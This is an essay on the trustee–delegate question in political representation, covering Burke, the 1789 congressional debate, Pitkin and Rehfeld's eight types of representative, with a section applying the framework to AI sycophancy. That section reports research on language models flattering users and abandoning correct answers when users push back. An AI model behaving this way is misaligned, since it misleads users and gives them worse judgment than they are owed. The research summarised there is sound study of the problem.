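# Whose Interests, Whose Judgment, What Sanction: Dividing the Trustee–Delegate Question, with an Application to AI Sycophancy

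## Trustees, delegates and the word "sycophancy"

Political theorists have long disagreed about how elected representatives should treat the wishes of their voters. Some think a representative should be a delegate, who does what his voters want, while others think he should be a trustee, who does what he judges best.

Economists and lawyers describe the relationship more generally as one between a principal and an agent who acts for the principal. Examples include a client and her solicitor, shareholders and a chief executive, and a constituency and its elected representative. The principal authorises the agent and holds the agent to account through sanctions, which are rewards or penalties that depend on how the agent acted, such as re-election or defeat, a bonus or dismissal. Problems arise when the two disagree, which happens often because people tend to appoint agents for matters they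 don't have the time or training to handle themselves.

In the traditional picture, a trustee pursues the good of the whole country, relies on his own judgment about what serves it, and cares little about the threat of losing office. A delegate pursues the good of his own constituents as they see it, and the threat of losing office moves him strongly. Each description combines three features, which the political theorist Andrew Rehfeld separated in 2009. Shorter definitions tend to hide this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, delegates follow their constituents' expressed preferences and trustees follow their own judgment about the proper course. That contrast concerns only judgment, but the same sentence adds that people often understand the trustee's course as the national interest. These are separate features, because a representative could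 follow his own judgment in the service of one town.

### Burke at Bristol

Writers usually quote Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* of 3 November 1774 for the trustee's side. Bristol was then Britain's second port and sent two members to the House of Commons. Burke joined the contest after voting began, won a close poll, and spoke once the sheriffs had declared the result. The other winner, Henry Cruger, spoke before him and supported binding instructions, meaning directions from constituents that a member must obey.

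In his best-known sentence, Burke says that a representative owes his constituents "not his industry only, but his judgement", and betrays them if he gives it up to their opinion. He had already granted that their wishes should weigh heavily with a representative, who should sacrifice his rest and pleasures to theirs and prefer their interest to his own. But he denied that a representative must obey them. If government were a matter of will, he said, theirs ought to prevail over his. He thought legislation was a matter of reason, however, and instructions settle the vote before anyone has heard the debate, so the people who decide may be three hundred miles from the people who listen to the arguments.

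Burke discussed whose good a member should serve in a separate passage. He told the electors that Parliament is an assembly of one nation with "one Interest, that of the whole", and that the member Bristol chooses is a member of Parliament. If a local interest plainly ran against the good of everyone else, Bristol's member should be as unwilling as any other to promote it. This argument and his argument about judgment are independent. A member who cared only about Bristol would still have reason to hear a debate before voting on Bristol's trade, and the merchants of Bristol could have instructed their member to vote for whatever served the empire.

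Burke had less to say about pressure in 1774. He warned of "the perilous extremes of servile compliance, or wild popularity", promised to be a faithful friend and servant, and told the voters, "A flatterer you do not wish for." He never used the word "trustee" in the speech. The closest he came was to call his judgment and conscience "a trust from Providence", which means that God, rather than the voters, had entrusted them to him.

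Six years later, Burke had annoyed many of the people who elected him by supporting trade concessions to Ireland, relief for Roman Catholics and a bill to soften the law on imprisonment for debt. In *A Speech of Edmund Burke, Esq. at the Guildhall, in Bristol* (1780), he admitted that he had not obeyed their instructions and said he had "maintained your interest, against your opinions". There he claims to have served Bristol's own good, though elsewhere in the speech he talks of a duty to both kingdoms, Britain and Ireland. His view of whose judgment should count had not changed. He told them they had chosen him to be a pillar of the state, not a weathercock, and said that whether people were pleased with his service "was their affair, not mine". Having a patron, Lord Rockingham, presumably made it easier for him to be indifferent to voters. He soon saw that he could not win, withdrew from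 the poll and accepted a safe seat from Rockingham, which he held until he retired in 1794.

### The 1789 debate on instructions

The House of Representatives in the first US Congress had the same quarrel on 15 August 1789, while working on the text that became the First Amendment. Thomas Tudor Tucker of South Carolina moved to add, alongside the people's right to assemble and petition, a right "to instruct their Representatives". Virginia and North Carolina had recommended this right, and he thought it the most important part of their proposals. Thomas Hartley of Pennsylvania replied at once, in a speech reprinted in the University of Chicago Press's *Debate in House of Representatives*.

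Like Burke, Hartley thought representatives met to consult for the common good. He doubted that the inhabitants of one district would understand the Union's interests better than a body drawn from every part of it, or that they would care more for the Union than the Union would for their district. Some of his points about judgment were practical. He argued that nobody can see the common good without looking at it from every side, and that if all the members arrived with conflicting orders, the House might be unable to pass any act. He also thought people tend to issue instructions when passions are high and parties are stirring them up. He wanted men with the firmness "to discover, and resist popular error".

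Yet Hartley called members "answerable" because their constituents could decline to re-elect them after two years. So he denied that voters could command a member but accepted that they could punish him. He did not say how much the prospect of punishment should influence a member during his term, and a reader could accept the rest of the speech and still think it should matter a lot or very little.

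Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts, on Tucker's side, drew a similar line. He believed the people had a right to bind their representatives, but he did not read the amendment as going that far. Under it, a member could still do as he pleased, and the voters could refuse to reelect him. John Page of Virginia thought instruction and representation were inseparable in a republic. James Madison imagined a member whose constituents order him to support a measure, but who is convinced by circumstances unknown to them that it would endanger the public. Madison thought the member need not sacrifice his own judgment. The people were free to tell their representatives what they wanted, but representatives had no duty to conform. This view fits the labels poorly, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Madison as the thinker most strongly associated with the delegate.

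Jeremiah Wadsworth of Connecticut said from experience that he had known representatives who disobeyed their instructions and were warmly re-elected, while others who obeyed against their own opinion earned lasting contempt. This is one politician's recollection, and a convenient one. If he was right, though, a member who badly wanted to keep his seat would sometimes do best by following his own judgment, and fear of the voters would not make him act as a delegate. The motion failed by 41 votes to 10, according to Teaching American History's *Debates over the Bill of Rights in the First Congress*.

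### Pitkin on mandate and independence

By the twentieth century the two sides had long been repeating themselves, and in *The Concept of Representation* Hanna Pitkin (1967) asked why neither had won. She called the dispute, over whether a representative should be bound by his constituents' wishes or free to pursue their welfare as he sees it, the mandate–independence controversy. She noticed that the question had become mixed up with others, such as local versus national interest and the role of parties, and tried to consider it separately.

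Many positions lie between the two poles. On the strictest mandate view, a representative truly represents only when he acts on explicit instructions. On a milder version, he has some discretion but must consult voters before he does anything new or controversial, and then obey them or resign. Near the other end, he does as he thinks best except where campaign promises bind him. At the very end, voters have no right even to demand promises.

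Pitkin rejected the idea that a representative can settle the trustee–delegate controversy by doing whatever his principal would have done. In her example, Jones, who is bad with figures, sends someone to a financial conference in his place. Jones would have given up on the figures and probably made the wrong decision, but nobody thinks his representative should do the same. The representative can do either what Jones would want or what is good for Jones, which is the original controversy again.

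Pitkin thought that "both sides are right" about what representation means. To represent people is to make them present although they are literally absent. If a member ignores what his constituents want, they are simply absent, so the mandate theorist has a point. If he only passes on their will, he is not really acting for them, because he is not acting, so the independence theorist has a point too. Pitkin therefore held that a representative must act in the principal's interest and in a way that is responsive to the principal's wishes. Those wishes need not prompt each act, but they must be "potentially there and potentially relevant".

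Most of the time this causes no conflict, since people usually want what is good for them. When their wishes and interest differ, her rule lets the representative go against his constituents only if he can justify it to them by showing why what they want would not serve their interest. A representative who is always at odds with the people he represents, and cannot give them such a reason, has stopped representing them. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article reports critics' objection that she never explains how to identify the constituents' interest. This gap is serious because the rule matters only when the two parties already disagree about what that interest is.

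Pitkin thought the rule fixes only outer limits. Within them, a writer's position depends on how able he thinks the rulers and the ruled are, and on whether he thinks reasoning can answer political questions. She read Burke as believing that interest has an "objective, impersonal, unattached reality", which means a member can be right about Bristol's interest even when everyone in Bristol is wrong. Without that belief, a member who acts "against your opinions" can seem to be simply disobeying his constituents.

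### Assistants and approval

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the three stages in which developers usually train these models. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a vast quantity of text. The developer then fine-tunes it on selected pairs of instructions and responses, which teaches it to answer requests rather than only continue text. The third stage is preference-based training, in which people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses many such choices to train a second model to predict people's ratings, then adjusts the assistant towards answers that the second model scores highly. Other methods skip the second model and directly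 make the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

"Sycophancy" usually means a model's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or validate them more than is warranted. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it by conflict with factual accuracy or sound judgment, and *Institutional AI* (2026) adds conflict with the user's long-run interests. Researchers also disagree about the definition in other ways. Their tests make the meaning more concrete. In one, a model answers a mathematical or medical question correctly, the user objects, and the researchers count how often the model abandons the right answer. In another, users describe themselves and their political or philosophical beliefs, then ask which side of an argument the model supports. In a third, the researchers take posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, select those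 where the forum blamed the poster, and count how often the model clears the poster of blame.

The old question about representatives arises here because an AI assistant resembles a representative in three ways. It acts for someone, namely the user who made the request and, less visibly, the company that supplies it. Its answer may differ from the one the user has in mind, as when a user is confident about a drug dose that medical texts contradict. And people's approval helped to shape it, though this likeness is looser than the others. Voters judge their own member after he has acted, and can do so again at the next election, whereas the people who rated an assistant's answers did so before the present user arrived and are usually not that user.

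It is also unclear how much of the agreeableness comes from the ratings. The common explanation, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* develops in detail, is that raters reward answers that accept their premises, the model trained to predict their ratings learns to favor agreement, and training against that model strengthens the habit. Yang and colleagues tested this on three families of open models whose developers had released a copy after each training stage. On three benchmarks, sycophancy scores after fine-tuning were already at least 92% of those after preference-based training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. Preference data can also transmit sycophancy while looking harmless. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), models acquired sycophantic agreement from the models that had generated their preference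 data, although no single example showed any.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, think sycophancy consists of two behaviours with different origins. Across 13 versions of open models, those fresh from pre-training already shifted their answers towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted further when it was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source. These models largely did not drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with later training did. This conflicts with the pushback test that Yang and colleagues ran, in which the pre-trained models gave way more often than the finished ones. The results may differ partly because a model fresh from pre-training has never learned to hold a conversation, so each team had to find its own way of getting it to have one.

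## Rehfeld's three questions and the eight types they produce

Sycophancy may turn out to be several behaviours that share a name. In *Representation Rethought* (2009), Andrew Rehfeld similarly argued that the dispute over trustees and delegates combines three distinctions, which he called aims, source of judgment and responsiveness. Theorists usually treat the dispute as a single question about how closely a representative's votes should match his constituents' preferences. Each distinction has two sides, and a representative's position on one doesn't determine his position on the others, so there are eight types of representative, including the trustee and the delegate.

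Rehfeld's earlier book about how countries sort voters into constituencies, *The Concept of Constituency* (2005), combined only two of the three distinctions. Its examples concern public spending. One representative pushes for more spending in her district because her constituents believe it would help them, and another because she herself believes it would. Two more support emergency relief that will mostly go to people outside their districts, one because her constituents think it best for the nation and the other because she thinks so herself. The book uses "trustee" and "delegate" only for the difference about judgment. Elections matter a good deal to its argument, but Rehfeld did not treat their effect as a way in which representatives differ until the 2009 article.

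### Aims, judgment and responsiveness

A representative's aims concern whose good he pursues, that of everyone or that of some part, such as a district, a class or a party. Pursuing the good of a part need not be selfish. Rehfeld points out in his 2005 book that people who want representatives to fight for their own constituents usually defend this by appeal to the common good, which they expect to emerge when every group has an advocate and the advocates bargain. So a member can care about the country and still aim each of his votes at the good of Bristol, because he thinks the country does best when every member votes for the good of his own constituency.

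Aims are a matter of degree because few people are wholly impartial or wholly partisan. A member might count a job lost in her district as heavily as two lost elsewhere, or put the nation first unless doing so would ruin her town. The good of the nation and the good of her constituents may also coincide, for instance when her constituents care most about the general good.

The source of judgment is the person or group whose view of that good guides the representative. He is self-reliant if he acts on his own view and dependent if he acts on someone else's. A delegate depends on his constituents, but a representative could also depend on his party, his church or a panel of experts. Most representatives combine self-reliance and dependence. One might defer to local farmers about drainage and rely on his own judgment about treaties, or he might give his constituents' opinion heavy weight but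 sometimes overrule it.

Responsiveness to sanction is how far the prospect of reward or penalty changes what the representative does. Rehfeld calls a strongly responsive representative "induced" and a weakly responsive one "gyroscopic", a word he took from the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who had used it for representatives who steer by an inner compass. This sense of "responsive" is narrower than the ordinary one, which often means only that politicians do what the public wants. A member is not responding to a sanction if he changes his vote because his constituents gave him a good argument, or follows their opinion because he thinks they know best. To measure a member's responsiveness, one would have to find out whether he would have voted differently if nobody could reward or punish him, and how large the reward or penalty had to be before it changed his vote.

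A representative's responsiveness to sanctions is also separate from whether any sanction exists. Burke, like any member with angry voters, faced defeat in 1780, but the threat seems to have changed his conduct very little. A member with a safe seat may never find out how he would respond to such a threat.

In their traditional senses, "trustee" and "delegate" each imply answers to all three questions, and the two sets of answers are opposite. This causes no confusion when a representative fits one of the terms on all three questions. When a senator fits neither term completely, two people can agree about everything she does and still disagree about whether she is a trustee, because one is thinking of her concern for the nation and the other of her fear of losing a primary election.

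None of the three definitions mentions elections, and Rehfeld concluded that they apply to any decision maker. A hospital manager, for example, also has to aim at someone's good, rely on someone's view of it, and respond more or less to the prospect of dismissal. He therefore thought that treating the trustee–delegate problem as unique to democratic representation was an important overstatement. The definitions also do not settle who has authority, meaning the right to decide how a decision is made.

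### The eight types

| Type | Pursues the good of | Relies on | Response to sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burkean trustee | all | own judgment | weak |
| Civil servant | all | others' judgment | weak |
| Madisonian lawmaker | all | own judgment | strong |
| Anti-Federalist | all | others' judgment | strong |
| Volunteer | a part | own judgment | weak |
| Ambassador | a part | others' judgment | weak |
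| Professional | a part | own judgment | strong |
| Pared-down delegate | a part | others' judgment | strong |

The Burkean trustee is the textbook trustee. The civil servant also works for the public as a whole, but he follows someone else's idea of what the public needs, such as the law or a minister's policy. Threats are less effective against him because he is hard to sack. The equivalent in a legislature would be a member who votes for whatever his constituents think best for the country, out of respect for their opinion and with no thought for his seat. He is hard to place on the traditional scale because he takes his view of every question from other people, like a delegate, but is concerned for the whole and indifferent to defeat, like a trustee.

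The Madisonian lawmaker forms his own view of the common good and worries about re-election. The description comes from *Federalist, no. 57*, Madison's defence of the proposed House of Representatives, published in February 1788. Madison wrote that every constitution should first find rulers with "most wisdom to discern, and most virtue to pursue the common good", and then take precautions to keep them virtuous while they hold office. He thought frequent elections were the most effective precaution.

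Rehfeld named another type after the Anti-Federalists, who opposed the Constitution. They thought the new House would be too small and its members too remote from ordinary people. One of them, writing as John DeWitt, asked readers how they would feel if a house of ten men replaced one with members from every town. In Rehfeld's table, an Anti-Federalist pursues the good of all as his constituents see it and fears their displeasure. The label fits the historical Anti-Federalists imperfectly because, according to Rehfeld's 2005 book, they wanted national representatives to speak for local interests, which would put them closer to the delegate.

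The other four types serve a part rather than the whole. A volunteer helps a particular group in the way he thinks best, and since the group neither pays nor employs him, it has little to threaten him with. An ambassador advances his own country's interests as his government defines them. Burke used the word when he said Parliament should not be a "congress of ambassadors" from hostile interests. To fit the type, an ambassador must follow instructions mainly from duty, as he would if nobody could recall him.

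A professional, such as a solicitor or a doctor, uses her own expertise on behalf of one client, who can take his business elsewhere. The pared-down delegate pursues his constituents' good as they see it and fears losing his seat. He matches the traditional delegate on all three questions, but the definition doesn't give his constituents a right to command him.

Rehfeld offered these names only as illustrations, and real cases don't always fit them. Real ambassadors worry about being recalled, civil servants want promotion, and some professionals have so many clients that losing one hardly matters. Disputing a label doesn't reveal a fault in the table, because the three columns define the type. Rehfeld went further in *The Concepts of Representation* (2011), a reply to Mansbridge, where he held that failing to find real instances of a type is not in itself a reason to reject it. That seems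 right about definitions, but it leaves open whether a table with few real examples in some of its cells is much use to someone studying an actual legislature.

### The vote on the military base

To illustrate the types, Rehfeld imagines a bill that would close a military base. The representative of the base's district judges that closing it would be good for the nation but bad for the district. His constituents judge that it would be bad for both and threaten to vote him out if he supports the bill.

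American politics has many such cases. According to *Another BRAC Now* (Smith and Preble 2018), members of Congress blocked all military base closures for more than a decade, starting in the 1970s. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2005) traces the Base Closure Act to repeated failures to close bases in a rational and timely way. Under the act, an independent commission draws up a list of closures that takes effect unless Congress rejects the whole list, so no member has to vote specifically to close the base in his own district.

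The threat is also believable. Krumins and Zhukov (2026) studied foreign bases, such as the American ones in Germany and South Korea, and found that withdrawals produce a large and lasting electoral backlash, which they attribute mainly to lost jobs. A country's own base does not carry the same symbolism of occupation or protection, but closing it eliminates jobs in the same way.

The Burkean trustee votes to close the base because he is concerned with the nation, thinks closure would benefit it, and is little influenced by the threat.

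Six types vote against closure. The civil servant wants what is best for the nation but takes his constituents' word that closure would harm it. The Anti-Federalist does the same and also fears them. The volunteer believes his constituents are wrong about the nation, but he is looking after the district and agrees with them that closure would harm it. The ambassador opposes closure because his constituents say it would hurt them, and would do so even if his seat were safe. The professional thinks closure is bad for her district and would suffer for supporting it. The pared-down delegate has both his constituents' opinion and their threat as reasons to oppose it.

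The Madisonian lawmaker is the remaining case. His own view of the common good gives him a reason to support closure, but the prospect of defeat gives him a reason to oppose it.

So an observer can infer very little about a representative from a vote against closure. It rules out only the Burkean trustee of the eight types, since a Madisonian lawmaker may give way. A vote in favour is more informative, because only a Burkean trustee or a Madisonian lawmaker who stood firm would have cast it. But even that inference depends on knowing what the representative believed. A volunteer who thought closure good for the district would also have voted for it.

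Changing the beliefs in the example separates more of the types. The first column of votes in the table below shows Rehfeld's case, and the other two apply his definitions to altered versions of it. In one, the representative thinks closure would also help the district, perhaps because the land would make a good commercial port. In the other, the constituents accept that closure would help the nation but still threaten to punish him because they would lose their jobs.

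| Type | Rehfeld's case | Representative thinks the district gains too | Constituents accept that the nation gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burkean trustee | for | for | for |
| Civil servant | against | against | for |
| Madisonian lawmaker | pulled both ways | pulled both ways | pulled both ways |
| Anti-Federalist | against | against | pulled both ways |
| Volunteer | against | for | against |
| Ambassador | against | against | against |
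| Professional | against | pulled both ways | against |
| Pared-down delegate | against | against | against |

The last column shows a feature of the Anti-Federalist that is hidden in Rehfeld's case. Constituents can have an opinion about the nation's good but punish their member according to their own good. When they do, the judgment he relies on conflicts with the sanction he fears, though both come from the same people.

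The ambassador and the pared-down delegate vote alike in every column. Both serve the district and follow their constituents' view of what would help it, and the only difference is that the delegate also fears them. As long as the threat comes from the same people whose view he follows, and they want what they say is good for them, it never changes what he does. An observer could tell the two types apart only if the threat came from someone else. Smith and Preble report that presidents and the Pentagon sometimes threatened to close a base to make a member support a policy he disliked. If his constituents also disliked the policy, and judged it worse for them than losing the base, an ambassador would refuse and a pared-down delegate might give in.

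### How can a self-reliant lawmaker also be responsive?

The Madisonian lawmaker relies on his own judgment, yet the threat of losing his seat changes what he does. If he gives in and votes to keep the base open, calling him self-reliant may seem odd. Mansbridge objected to separating judgment from sanction partly for reasons like this.

Rehfeld's definitions allow for the combination because the source of judgment concerns how a representative arrives at a view of what is good, and responsiveness concerns what he then does. The lawmaker who gives in still thinks his constituents are mistaken, and he would vote the other way if the ballot were secret. An Anti-Federalist in the same seat would vote as they wish with a clear conscience. Both cast the same vote, but new information affects them differently. A study showing that closure would save a great deal of money would matter to the Madisonian,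 who might decide that the saving was worth losing his seat. It would make no difference to the Anti-Federalist unless it convinced his constituents.

Because responsiveness is a matter of degree, the Madisonian's vote depends on how much good he thinks closure would do and how much he minds losing. We therefore can't definitely predict his vote without knowing how strong the threat is. The Burkean trustee and the pared-down delegate largely avoid this weakness, because the trustee gives the threat little weight and the delegate usually already favors the vote it pushes him toward.

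Madison gave sanctions a different purpose. In *Federalist* no. 57, the danger is that representatives will sacrifice the many to the few, and elections are meant to keep them faithful. He expected frequent elections to give members "an habitual recollection of their dependence on the people". He also listed gratitude, vanity, ambition and having to live under their own laws among the things that would keep them loyal to the people. These safeguards all protect the lawmaker's aims. A member who is tempted to favour his friends remembers that he must soon face the voters and goes back to using his judgment for the public, so the threat supports his judgment.

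In the case of the base, though, the member's constituents are threatening to punish him for an honest judgment about the nation, and nobody suspects him of favouring his friends. The threat of punishment can protect his aims in one case and work against them in another, depending on who holds the power to punish. That question was a large part of the 2005 book.

Rehfeld read Madison as wanting large districts so that no local interest could dominate a member. In the spring of 1787, writing about the failings of the state governments, Madison included the "inhabitants of different districts" in his list of factions, and he did so again at the Constitutional Convention in June. By November, in *Federalist*, no. 10, which defends the national government, the list no longer included districts. Rehfeld's explanation is that a national district, with one member for every thirty thousand people,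 would hold so many local interests that the member would be beholden to none of them. He allowed that the evidence is only suggestive, since it rests on an omission and "district" could also mean a region.

He then took the idea much further than Madison had. Suppose the state randomly assigned each citizen, for life, to a constituency with no location, so that every constituency was a small copy of the nation. The base's workers would be scattered thinly across all of them. A member who cared only about his own constituents would then be working for the nation's good, and a member who cared only about his seat would have reason to act as if he cared about the nation. In the base example, the threat would lose most of its force or come from people who stood to gain from closure. The scheme, which Rehfeld called a thought experiment, would have its own problems. He admits, for example, that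 a permanent minority could lose every seat. But it shows that the Madisonian's difficulty comes partly from how constituencies are formed and can arise without a general conflict between judgment and sanction.

Voters' knowledge also matters. Stanford GSB (2011) describes a formal model of an incumbent who wants re-election and knows more than the public about which policy would work. If voters are unlikely to find out whether he chose correctly, he does best by choosing the popular policy, even when he thinks it is probably wrong. If they are likely to find out before the election, he can do better by choosing the unpopular policy and being judged on its results. Such a member might follow his own judgment because he is responsive to sanction, which fits Wadsworth's recollection in the 1789 debate.

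However, the model fits a base closure badly. A closure eliminates jobs immediately and in one place, while the savings are spread over the whole country and may be hard to see. Even constituents who came to agree that the closure was right for the nation might vote against the member for what it did to their town. In the model, the public wants the policy that serves it but is unsure which one that is, whereas Rehfeld's voters may also want something different from what the member wants.

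The member can also try to change constituents' minds. Rehfeld notes in his 2005 book that a representative is constrained by how many of her constituents hold a view and how strongly they hold it. If most oppose her but not strongly, she may be able to persuade them with reasons, which reduces the threat to her seat. If most oppose her strongly, she can still vote as she thinks best, but at greater risk of losing it.

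### Votes that match opinions

Much of the empirical research on representation measures how often legislators vote as their constituents would wish. Researchers call this match "congruence" and often treat more of it as better representation. Rehfeld objected to this. As the base example shows, a match can come about in several ways, and only some of them are what people have in mind when they praise a representative for listening. A volunteer who happens to agree with the district scores as well as a delegate who obeys it. A low score is a fault only if representatives ought to follow their constituents' opinion, which is the matter in dispute. A Burkean would say that a member who always matches their opinion has probably stopped using his judgment.

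Matsusaka (2026), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents*, found that a legislator's own ideology was by far the most important factor in explaining whether they voted as their constituents preferred. When ideology and constituents' preferences conflicted, legislators followed their ideology 72% of the time. He found little evidence that the wish to be re-elected had any effect. Legislators from competitive districts were no more likely to vote with their constituents than those from safe districts, and legislators without term limits were no more likely to do so than those with them.

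The study shows when votes match opinions, and it also bears on responsiveness, since competitive elections ought to matter to an induced legislator. But "ideology" combines two of Rehfeld's distinctions. A legislator who votes against his district on principle may be putting the country first, or he may have his own idea of what the district needs. The first is a Burkean trustee and the second a volunteer, and a congruence score records the same failure for both.

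Constituents' opinion and their interest can also diverge, as in the votes that *Representation When Constituent Opinion and District Conditions Collide* examines. In 2007 Congress passed a bill on children's health insurance, President George W. Bush vetoed it, and the House failed to override him. Some members represented districts that were poorer than average, and so more likely to benefit from the programme, but also more opposed to it than average. Members from such "conflicted districts" were among the 44 Republicans and two Democrats who broke with their parties on the override. A vote for the programme by a member from one of these districts would be poor representation by a congruence measure but good representation by a measure based on poverty rates.

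Poverty rates do not give a neutral answer, though. They show who would receive the benefits, but whether the benefits make a district better off is a further judgment. Some residents evidently rejected that judgment, and a researcher who uses the rate substitutes her own for theirs. Replacing opinion with interest as the standard therefore shifts the dispute over whose judgment counts from legislators to researchers. Rehfeld's point still holds, because anyone who scores representatives has to say whose good they should serve and who decides what serves it.

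Congruence can still have a more modest use. Under Pitkin's rule, a record of mismatches would show who owes constituents an explanation, but not whether the explanation is any good.

### Questions the table leaves out

Rehfeld's three distinctions leave out some ways representatives can differ, and he set aside, for example, whether a representative pursues people's good today or in the long term. Closing the base might ruin the town for ten years and leave it richer in thirty. Two volunteers who are both devoted to the district and rely on their own judgment could accept that forecast and vote on opposite sides. They would also be serving partly different people, because some present residents will have died or moved away before the thirty years are up.

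Another question is whether a representative who depends on his constituents' judgment should follow their actual opinion or the opinion they would hold if they were better informed. Adding both questions to the table would give it 24 cells instead of eight. The time horizon would double the number, and judgment would have three settings (the representative's own, the constituents' actual opinion, and their informed opinion) instead of two.

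Informed opinion may look like a sensible compromise, and it meets Burke's complaint that instructions come before the debate. Rehfeld's 2005 book describes a representative who debates in good faith but considers each argument as he believes his constituents would. Their reasons for changing their minds might differ from his, and he would follow theirs, so he would be open to persuasion but still dependent on their judgment.

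The representative has to work out for himself what his constituents would think if they were better informed. His guess may be good if the missing fact is small and their values are well known. A town that opposes closure only because it believes the base is profitable would presumably reconsider on learning otherwise. But the more of their opinion he corrects, the more the result depends on his own view of what a well-informed person would believe. In the extreme case, he votes against everything they have told him because he thinks they would agree with him if they knew what he knows. Burke's claim to have maintained Bristol's interest against its opinions comes close to this. A Bristol voter could not easily have told whether Burke was relying on what the town would think if it were better informed or on his own judgment.

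## Who has the right to set the answers

Rehfeld's three distinctions describe how a representative reaches a decision, but not whether he has the right to decide that way. A Bristol merchant in 1780 might have agreed that Burke cared about the town, thought for himself and hardly minded losing his seat, and still have objected that the town had never given him permission to think for himself. Rehfeld treated this question of authority as separate from aims, judgment and responsiveness.

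A legislator's right to cast a vote is separate from the right to decide how he should cast it, and different people can hold these rights. Suppose a woman in hospital asks her brother to vote for her by proxy. Only he may cast her vote, but she chooses the candidate. If he marks a different name, the vote still counts, but he has wronged her.

In a legislature, everyone accepts that the member casts the vote. Even Tucker, who wanted the US Constitution to include a right to instruct representatives, did not suggest that the voters of South Carolina should vote in the House themselves. He and Madison disagreed about who has the right to decide how the member votes. According to Hvid (2024), liberal democracies today favour the "free mandate", which leaves this right with the member, over the "imperative mandate", under which constituents can bind him. Hvid thinks that liberal principles leave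 more room for binding instructions than most people assume.

People usually defend the free mandate by saying that it lets members pursue the national interest. But a member could use the same freedom to do favours for his home town, or to vote for whatever the town wants. A free mandate gives members the right to choose without determining how they use it, so it doesn't turn them into trustees.

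### The instructed trustee and the independent delegate

Rehfeld described two cases that sound like contradictions. One is the instructed trustee. Suppose the people of a district order their new representative to do what she thinks best for the country and to ignore whether they will re-elect her. If she obeys, she is a trustee on all three questions, but she is acting that way because her constituents told her to.

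Suppose that nobody has given a representative any instructions, and everyone agrees that his votes are his to decide. If he chooses to vote as the people of his district think best, because he believes they understand their own lives better than he does, he is an independent delegate. Under a free mandate, every delegate is legally independent, because his constituents have no legal power to command him. They may still have a moral right to his obedience, as John Page seems to have believed in 1789 when he called instruction and representation inseparable.

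In Rehfeld's rule "Follow X", X is the judgment that guides the vote, which might be the representative's own, his constituents' or his party's. The source of judgment is whoever's judgment X is, and authority belongs to whoever has the right to choose X.

| | Constituents have the right to choose X | Representative has the right to choose X |
|---|---|---|
| X is the representative's judgment | Instructed trustee | Burke, on his own account |
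| X is the constituents' judgment | Delegate under binding instructions | Independent delegate |

Burke and an instructed trustee who shared his opinions could cast identical votes for twenty years. They would differ when someone wanted to change the rule. If the trustee's district now ordered her to vote as it wished on trade, she would have to comply, whereas Burke would have weighed its opinion and then voted as he saw fit. The independent delegate can also abandon his rule whenever he likes. He might owe his constituents an explanation, especially if he had campaigned on the rule, but the decision would be his.

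The two also answer for their votes differently. If the instructed trustee votes to close the military base and the town suffers, people there can say she judged badly but not that she overstepped. If the independent delegate votes to keep a wasteful base open because the town wants it, he can't excuse himself by saying he had orders.

The distinction between self-reliant and dependent judgment works only if "source of judgment" refers to the view that guides the vote on the bill. The choice of whose view to follow is a separate question. One could object that the independent delegate is self-reliant because he used his own judgment when he decided to defer. But a soldier who obeys every order also decided at some point to obey, so by this reasoning he and almost everyone else would be self-reliant, and the word would stop being useful. Similarly, the instructed trustee depends on her constituents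 for her rule but not for her opinion of the base.

Authority also differs from the power to punish. A mugger can make someone hand over a wallet without having any right to it, and voters can frighten a member into obeying whether or not they have the right to command him. The difference matters for the instructed trustee, because the voters have ordered her to ignore what they may do to her. If she obeyed only because she feared punishment, she would be responding to a sanction, which they told her not to do. She can fully comply only if she has some other reason to treat the order as binding, such as respect for their right to give it.

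Real elections rarely make it clear who chose the rule. A candidate who promises to vote according to her conscience and then wins easily might take the result as an order to do so, or as consent to something she had the right to do anyway. Many of her voters probably chose her for other reasons, such as her position on taxes.

### Monarchs and citizens

Rehfeld's three questions also arise for people who, like the hospital manager, represent nobody. An absolute monarch deciding whether to close a fortress needs no one's permission, but he still has to choose between the good of the kingdom and the good of his family, decide whether to trust his own judgment or his ministers', and consider how much the risk of a revolt should influence him.

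Citizens in a direct democracy, who vote on the laws themselves, are in a similar position. A citizen might vote for whatever is best for the country or for her own street. She might study the proposal or follow her union's advice. If the vote is by show of hands, her neighbours may refuse to speak to her afterwards. A secret ballot would remove most of that pressure without changing whose good she cares about or whose opinion she trusts. Like the monarch, she could be any of the eight types.

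Rehfeld concluded in *Democratic Lawmaking and Political Representation* that there is no ethics particular to political representation. Knowing that someone is a representative does not tell us how she should vote. In his view, the substantive problem is the familiar conflict between democratic authority and justice, in which someone could do what ought to be done but the people affected do not approve. A member who believes the base should close despite her constituents' opposition has this problem, as would a monarch who wanted to close it or a national majority that closed it by referendum against the town's wishes.

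This fits his general theory of what a representative is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theory as holding that someone is a representative if the relevant audience accepts him as one. A dictator's envoy to a peace conference would qualify if the other governments accepted him, however badly he treated the people he spoke for. If acceptance is enough, it is hard to see how being a representative could bring many duties.

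An obvious reply is that representation supplies part of the answer to each question. A monarch can ask whose good to pursue without anyone in particular having a claim on him. The member for Bristol has a narrower choice, because his constituents chose him, can remove him and can ask him to explain himself. A citizen can vote in a referendum without thinking of Bristol, but its member would have misunderstood his job if he never considered his constituents.

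Mansbridge (2011), in *Clarifying the Concept of Representation*, thought Rehfeld's analysis emphasised the characteristics of individual representatives. She wanted researchers also to study representatives' relationships with constituents and the wider system of elected and unelected representatives. Rehfeld answered that a concept is more useful if it emphasises one side of a relationship rather than both, and that theorists need concepts that apply beyond democracies.

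I think the reply succeeds for sanctions and mostly fails for aims.

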